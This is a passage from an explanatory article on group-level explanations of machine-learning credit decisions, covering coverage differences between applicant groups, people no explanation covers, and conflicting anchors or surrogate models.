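One fixed change was almost enough for the credit data but not for the wines or digits. Varying the size of the change usually helped, although GLOBE-CE failed completely on the digits. Furman and colleagues' method can also find a separate direction for each of several groups. In a credit example limited to five features that applicants could change fairly quickly, it found six groups. Some needed mainly to build a record of satisfactory accounts, and others to reduce their revolving debt.

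Shared changes may also help people understand a model. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) reports a user study in which these changes helped participants learn how the system worked. The paper suggests that people who see the same change in several cases can form a common explanation and apply it to similar cases.

Coverage can differ between groups of applicants. If a change helps 80% of 900 rejected men and 20% of 100 rejected women, its overall coverage is 74%, which hides the difference. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) therefore include fairness between groups in the search for changes. They also want similar people to get similar advice. In their example of the problem, two applicants with comparable finances are refused a loan, but one is told to earn $10,000 more and the other to find a co-signer and improve their credit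 score.

Low coverage can also distort comparisons of how hard it is for different groups to get accepted. Ley and colleagues point out that a change may apply to only a few members of a group. If those few were already close to acceptance, the average change needed will look small even though most of the group would need to change much more.

### Points that no explanation covers

Greedy selection favours common patterns, so the people it leaves out may have something in common. If the model rejects 30 of 1,000 applicants for an unusual reason, a rule that describes all 30 adds only three percentage points of coverage and may never be selected. The lender should report how many people the set leaves out and check whether they form a recognizable group. If they do, the lender can add an explanation for that group, even if a different one would cover more people.

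The remaining applicants still need individual explanations. Giving them the nearest explanation in the set would hide that the set doesn't cover them, and could mislead them. Seppäläinen and colleagues also suggest that a new record may be an outlier if none of the chosen surrogates fits it, so an uncovered case may be worth checking for data errors.

### Points where explanations disagree

Submodular pick makes conflicts between anchors less likely, because it favours anchors with little overlap. If two anchors in the set still predict opposite decisions for an applicant, the lender can run the model to see which one is wrong. The lender should not show the applicant both anchors as if each were reliable.

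Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) prove in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* that when rules are correct only on a sample, no method can always provide an explanation, leave out every unnecessary condition and also guarantee that explanations of different predictions never apply to the same case. For example, the earlier rules "milks its young" and "lays eggs" conflict because both apply to a platypus. Changing them to "milks its young and does not lay eggs" and "lays eggs and does not milk its young" would remove the conflict, but neither rule would then apply to the platypus, so it would have no explanation.

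Two surrogates can make similar predictions for different reasons. If the model puts an applicant's risk at 0.70, one surrogate might predict 0.68 mainly because of the credit score, and another 0.72 mainly because of the loan amount. Both are accurate for this applicant, so coverage gives no reason to prefer either. Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest using all the surrogates that fit a record to estimate how uncertain its explanation is. If the credit score's weight varies widely among them, the lender shouldn't present any one of those weights as the reason for the decision.
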